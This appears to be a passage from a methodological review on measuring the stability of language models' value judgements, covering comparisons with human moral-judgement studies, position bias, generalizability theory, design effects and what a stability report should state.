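Each correlation is calculated from only ten values, so a single result of 0.32 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models would normally narrow this range, but their choices were so similar, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, that they hardly count as separate tests. The advice questions therefore have high agreement but low reliability, because the answers are repeatable but barely distinguish one model from another.

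The average choices of people and models also correlated at 0.99, perhaps because some of the actions were better advice than others. A person who values pleasure might still not tell someone in debt to book a holiday. If so, the questionnaire would predict choices poorly even for someone with clear values who acted on them.

Other teams have found similarly weak links with different methods. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task, according to the review by Didenko and colleagues. Shen and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight a model gave a value and its ratings of matching actions.

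The same review describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I like parties" and "I avoid parties", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. The models tended to agree with both or disagree with both. If the statements are all worded in the same direction, this tendency makes a model's answers look highly consistent, even though they depend on the form of the question rather than its content.

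### How often people repeat a moral judgement

Human answers to moral questions are also far from perfectly stable. The figures for people in the table come from studies with different measures, so they are only a rough guide.

| What stayed or changed between answers | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Easy choices between kidney patients, over two weeks | about 99% |
| Contested choices between kidney patients, over two weeks | 82–90% |
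| Trolley-style dilemmas, after about a week | 80–92% |
| Four-option advice questions, in one session | 69% |
| Moral cases with another framing (estimate) | about 80% |
| Identical prompts, Lee's eight models | 92–99% |

The kidney figures come from two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked 112 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. In the second study, the typical response time was 5 or 6 seconds for the easy pairs and 6 or 7 for the contested ones.

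Boerstler and colleagues count how often people gave their own most common answer, so the figure can't fall below 50 per cent. It is also higher than the rate at which two answers picked at random match. For the three contested pairs in the second study, the published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person match about 80 per cent of the time. The models' cross-variant agreement in PRISM is similar, at 74 to 88 per cent. But PRISM also includes easy dilemmas and changes the whole story, while Boerstler and colleagues only rearranged the information.

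The trolley figure comes from an earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite, in which people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 per cent reversed their verdict. Most of them don't seem to have reconsidered their first answer, since fewer than a fifth of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma.

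In the study by Huang and colleagues, people repeated their choice on only 69 per cent of the questions they were asked again in the same session with the options reordered. Each question had four options, so random answers would match only a quarter of the time, and the figure can't be compared directly with the much higher kidney results. Tiredness may also have lowered this figure, since the questionnaire took about two hours.

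### How often framing changes a person's verdict

Most studies of framing give each of two groups a different version of a case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected results from such studies. In one experiment, people read stories about a man who lies to sell a faulty car. Among those who read about a stranger buying the car first and a friend buying it last, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse. With the order reversed, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton infers from this difference that about 22 per cent of people would have judged differently if they had read the stories in the other order.

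On average, the significant framing effects in the review changed about 20 per cent of judgements. Demaree-Cotton argues that judgements that stay the same 80 per cent of the time when the frame changes may be reliable enough to trust until there is a reason not to. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, replies that framing can also change how strongly people hold a judgement, even when the verdict stays the same. A forced choice can't show that change in people or in models.

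The 20 per cent estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out comparisons with no significant effect, so it exaggerates the influence of a typical frame. However, it compares groups, so it can miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. In one dilemma from the review, "Jim" can save several captives by shooting one. Changing "Jim" to "you" cut the share of ordinary people who thought he was obliged to shoot from 53 to 19 per cent, but raised it among philosophers from 9 to 36 per cent. In a group with equal numbers of both, the share would have fallen only from 31 to 27.5 per cent.

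Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar criticism of comparisons between groups in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They tested four types of framing by giving the same people both versions. Framing effects seem well established. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts the solid record of framing research with the failed replications of research on priming, the influence of subtle cues on later judgements. Expertise doesn't seem to reduce framing effects much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that philosophers who specialised in the issues were less affected by framing or order.

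### Why people and models are hard to compare

The human framing estimate can't be put on the same scale as PCS or cross-variant agreement. A 20-point difference between groups could mean that one person in five reverses a firm judgement, or that everyone's probability of a choice moves by 0.2. Under the formula W − B = (p − q)², averaged over people, the first adds 20 points of disagreement and the second adds only 4.

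People may also remember a question and repeat their answer to seem consistent. Boerstler and colleagues rearranged the features partly to prevent this. A model in a fresh session can't remember its earlier answer.

The questions differ as well. Boerstler and colleagues chose their contested pairs because people disagreed about them, while a model's TRR in PRISM averages over both close and one-sided dilemmas. Each human figure is also an average over many people, some of whom hardly ever change their answers, whereas each of Lee's figures describes one model that answered many dilemmas.

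Lee's models changed fewer answers than people usually do on contested questions, but running them at temperature 0 may explain part of the difference. At temperature 1, they might have changed their answers about as often as people do.

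## How to design and report a stability study

A tester can separate framing sensitivity, position bias, noise and drift by collecting pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. The tester needs several answers to every prompt and a second session some weeks after the first. The example below uses 200 base conditions and one model.

### A worked design

The tester fixes five wordings of each base condition before the study starts and uses them for every model. All five wordings of the hospital question would describe the same patient, risk and deadline. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what prompt variants must share to measure the same thing: the task, any inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method.

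In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection begins. But wordings that are too similar, such as those that differ only by a comma, will hide the sensitivity the tester wants to measure. Publishing the wordings lets others judge whether they are equivalent and whether they differ enough.

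Every wording appears in both option orders, with security as option A in one and option B in the other. That makes 200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 prompts. The tester sends them in fresh sessions with response caching turned off.

| Session | Temperature | Repeats of each prompt | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Deployment setting | 5 | 10,000 |
| First | 0 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Second, four weeks later | Deployment setting | 2 | 4,000 |
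| Second, four weeks later | 0 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | 22,000 |

The deployment setting is the temperature at which people will use the system. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, don't accept temperature zero. For these models, the tester leaves out the temperature-zero rows and needs 14,000 calls, about as many as each model received for PRISM's values layer.

A session of this size is practical. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports 11,528 calls to eight models in 102 minutes. Hung went through the whole set once before repeating any of it, so that if the money ran out, the study would lose complete rounds rather than have scattered gaps. This order also helps if the service changes halfway through the session, because the change affects every wording about equally and the tester is less likely to mistake it for a framing effect.

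### Which comparison estimates which source

Each comparison below measures how often two answers to the same base condition favour the same value, whichever letter labels it. The percentages are invented.

| What differs between the two answers | Agreement | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same prompt, same session | 90% | Noise causes 10 points of disagreement |
| Only the order of the options | 86% | Position adds 4 points |
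| Only the wording | 80% | Framing adds 10 points |
| Only the session | 88% | Drift adds 2 points |

The last three results are gaps, calculated by subtracting each agreement figure from the 90 per cent in the first row. As in the earlier split between framing and noise, each gap is the average squared change in the model's probability of choosing security. A 4-point gap after a swap could therefore come from small shifts on every base condition or complete reversals on a few. The five repeats per prompt help to show which.

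A study of drift should compare agreement between the two sessions with the average same-prompt agreement within each session. The second session also needs at least two repeats, because an update might make a model noisier as well as change its preferences.

To measure position bias, Didenko and colleagues recommend looking at how often the model picks each position across both orders and how often its choice changes after a swap. A tester can't check whether accuracy falls when the options move, because value questions have no right answers. A report should give the rate of changes after a swap alongside the noise figure. In the invented example, 14 per cent of choices change after a swap, but 10 per cent would have changed anyway.

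The temperature-zero answers belong in a separate table. If the framing gap is much larger at temperature zero than at the deployment setting, many of the changed answers probably come from near-ties in the model's answer probabilities.

A drift gap shows that something changed between the sessions but doesn't identify the cause. As a partial control, the tester can run a fixed copy of an open model on their own machine in both sessions. If its answers change too, the tester should suspect the testing software before blaming an update to the commercial model.

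### Where more answers help: generalizability theory

With a larger budget, the tester could add base conditions, wordings, repeats or sessions. The tester can predict how much each would improve reliability by using generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory treats a score as one sample from all the scores the tester could have obtained with other dilemmas, wordings and dates. These sources of variation are called facets. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

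Suppose the aim is to rank models by how often they choose security. The generalizability coefficient takes the same form as the earlier reliability formula, V(model) / (V(model) + error), where V(model) is the variance of the models' true scores. With *c* base conditions, *w* wordings of each, *s* sessions and *r* repeats, and leaving option order aside, the error is

error = V(condition)/c + V(wording)/(c × w) + V(session)/s + V(repeat)/(c × w × s × r)

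Here V(condition) measures how much the differences between models change from one dilemma to the next, and V(wording) and V(session) measure how much they change across wordings and dates. V(repeat) is noise, and its term is usually small even before the tester adds repeats because it has the largest divisor.

The next table uses invented variances, in squared percentage points: 100 for models, 900 for conditions, 400 for wordings, 500 for repeats and 0 for sessions.

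| Design, with one session | Answers per model | Error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 conditions, 5 wordings, 1 repeat | 1,000 | 5.4 | 0.949 |
| 200 conditions, 5 wordings, 20 repeats | 20,000 | 4.9 | 0.953 |
| 400 conditions, 5 wordings, 1 repeat | 2,000 | 2.7 | 0.974 |

Doubling the number of dilemmas halves the error, whereas asking each original dilemma twenty times takes ten times as many queries and reduces the error by less than a tenth.

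Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, found the same pattern in real data. Three models answered questions about 20 Central and Eastern European brands in eight languages, and a program scored the tone of 12,933 answers. The coefficient measured how well these scores could rank the brands. Didenko and colleagues report that increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. These figures imply that noise made up about 8 per cent of the error with one repeat, so even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.366.

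The low coefficient is harder to interpret. The scoring program rated 92 per cent of the answers as exactly neutral, and in a later revision Żatuchin warns that differences between languages may come from the program. But the point about repeats follows from the formula, whatever the scores mean.

Hung's study is closer to value judgements. It covered 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. It measured models' preferences with five kinds of question, including a forced choice and a direct request for an exchange rate between two outcomes. Hung's decision study predicts how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would generalise to other questions. Asking one kind of question ten times gives a coefficient of 0.11, while asking ten kinds once each gives 0.35. The published variances imply that unlimited repeats of one kind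 would raise the coefficient to only about 0.12.

These five formats differ far more than paraphrases do, so the result probably overstates how much a few extra wordings would help in a study like PRISM. Hung also had to drop three of the eight models for lack of usable answers. Even so, repeating the same question was clearly a poor use of the budget.

Whether differences in wording count as error depends on the claim being made. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that reliability depends on what the tester measures, the conditions the conclusion should cover, and the study design, so no set of questions is reliable in itself. If a hospital always uses one standard template, its tester needs to know only how the model responds to that template. Kishore makes the same distinction for models. When a researcher wants conclusions only about the three models tested, disagreements between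 those models no longer count as error and the coefficient rises, but the conclusion is narrower.

A study still needs some repeated runs, because one answer per prompt can't show how noisy the answers are. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason. The worked design uses five at the deployment setting because its main purpose is to separate noise from framing. A study that only ranked models could use two runs and include more dilemmas instead.

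### Repeats or option swaps

Repeating a question in the same order can't correct for position bias. Suppose a model would choose security with probability 0.55 if position had no effect, but being option A adds 0.15 to that probability and being option B subtracts 0.15. Ten repeats with security as A give an estimate near 0.70, and more repeats make that estimate more precise without moving it closer to 0.55. Splitting the ten repeats evenly between the two orders gives an estimate near 0.55.

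Averaging the two orders fully corrects the bias here because the bias is equally strong in both. When the model is close to certain, position can't push the probability much further in one direction, so the average is slightly off. It is still usually closer to the right probability than the result from either order alone, and the difference between the orders shows the bias.

Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the one cited earlier on noise) compared repeating a judgement with swapping the order of the replies. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged each pair of replies six times, either all in one order or three times in each order. GPT-4's agreement with people was 60.9 per cent with repeats alone and 62.5 per cent with swaps. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6 and 58.7 per cent.

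These gains are small, and differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance. The stronger reason to swap the order is that six samples in one order can't show whether the model preferred the first reply for its content or its position. With two options, a full swap only doubles the number of prompts, and the tester can offset that by halving the repeats of each prompt.

### Why 10,000 answers are not 10,000 observations

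In the first session, the model gives 10,000 answers at the deployment temperature, but these are 50 answers for each of only 200 base conditions. If it strongly favours security in the hospital case, most of its 50 answers to that case will be the same and add little information. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent therefore makes the results look far more precise than they are.

The design effect measures the problem. It is the factor by which the true variance of an average exceeds the variance a tester would calculate by assuming independence:

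design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here *n* is the number of answers per base condition and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two answers to the same condition are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if answers to the same condition always match. With 50 answers per condition and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4. The 10,000 answers then carry about as much information as 329 independent ones.

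Suppose all 200 dilemmas set security against self-direction, and the model chooses security 60 per cent of the time. A tester who assumed independence would report a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point. The correct interval is about ±5.3 percentage points, which is too wide to establish many differences between models.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each with two prompts. Intervals that assumed independence were only about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. After the correction, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14 per cent for the typical model and 23 per cent for the model that gained most.

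Those limits apply to coding at a temperature of 0.3, where models passed or failed most problems on all five attempts. A set of dilemmas with more near-ties would gain more from repetition. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of two or three runs to find out how much repetition helps, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

A tester doesn't need the formula to get a correct interval. The simplest method is to resample base conditions:

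1. Draw 200 base conditions at random from the original 200, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn condition together, including every wording, order and repeat.
3. Recalculate the agreement figures and the gaps between them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

To compare two models, the tester should use the same drawn conditions for both in each round. An unusually one-sided dilemma then affects both scores, and much of its influence cancels out when the scores are compared.

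This interval treats the 200 dilemmas as a sample of those the tester might have written. A tester interested only in these 200 should keep them fixed and resample the repeats within each prompt, which gives a narrower interval. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval based on independence was about twice as wide as necessary for this purpose on their programming problems. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the interval too narrow or too wide, depending on whether the tester wants to generalise beyond the dilemmas used.

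### One answer or an average

An average can be reliable even if single answers vary widely. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used averages to study whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers showed a model ten sentences at a time, drawn at random from a set of 68, and asked it to rate each one from −10 to 10. They did this 100 times for each kind of value, so a sentence received about 15 ratings on average. Even with greedy decoding, a sentence's rating could change depending on the other nine sentences in the list.

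A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how much averaging helps. If a single answer has reliability ρ, the average of *k* answers has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If single ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, averages of 15 ratings would have a reliability of 0.94. A researcher could then rank the sentences with some confidence by their average ratings, but not by single ratings.

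Averaging ratings removes only the errors that vary from one rating to the next. In the same study, Qwen2.5 7B scored a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. More ratings would have made the first score more precise without making it a better measure of grammar.

The number of answers to average depends on what the tester wants to tell apart. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) counted the brands that models named in answers to 250 different questions. Reliability was high, at 0.84 for a single answer and 0.96 for an average of five, because some questions drew many more brands than others. For Gemini's answers to five versions of one question about gifts, an average of five answers had a reliability of only 0.27 (confidence interval 0 to 0.52).

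Żatuchin therefore gives no fixed number of repeats. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the rule is to estimate both variances in a pilot and use

repeats = 4 × noise variance / variance between the things compared

Five repeats per prompt are enough to estimate an average framing gap over 200 base conditions, but often too few to identify which wording changed the answer to a particular dilemma, such as the hospital case. A tester who needs that detail can add repeats for a handful of dilemmas.

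For a patient whose doctor consults the model only once, same-prompt agreement matters more than the reliability of any average.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a stability score or compare it with another study:

- The formula, including how many answers must match, and the score that random answers would get.
- Pairwise agreement as well as unanimity, preferably with the number of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits.
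- Every score for every model, with an interval.
- The temperature the service actually applied, as well as the one the tester requested. If the service doesn't confirm the setting, the report should say so. It should also give the reasoning effort.
- The exact model version, the company that hosted it, and the dates of both sessions for each model.
- The number of refusals, unreadable replies and exclusions, for each model and each version of the question.

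Refusals need particular care because they are rarely spread evenly. In Hung's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer on every call, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 63 per cent of calls and refused 18 per cent. Across all models, 72 per cent of requests for an exchange rate produced usable answers, compared with 92 per cent of requests for a rating on a scale with verbal labels.

Leaving out refusals can make a model look more stable than it is, since it may refuse the closest dilemmas and answer the easy ones. Counting every refusal as a change can make a model look less stable than it is, because one that refuses the same dilemma every time is behaving consistently. It is safest to calculate agreement twice, once with refusals as a third possible answer and once without them, and to report both figures.

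Publishing the individual answers and the analysis code lets others find mistakes that no summary would reveal. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended 5, 10 or 15 repeats for studies of increasing rigour. Żatuchin withdrew that advice after discovering that the analysis had replaced the real data with synthetic data. One test for drift had used real files, but it analysed how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer.
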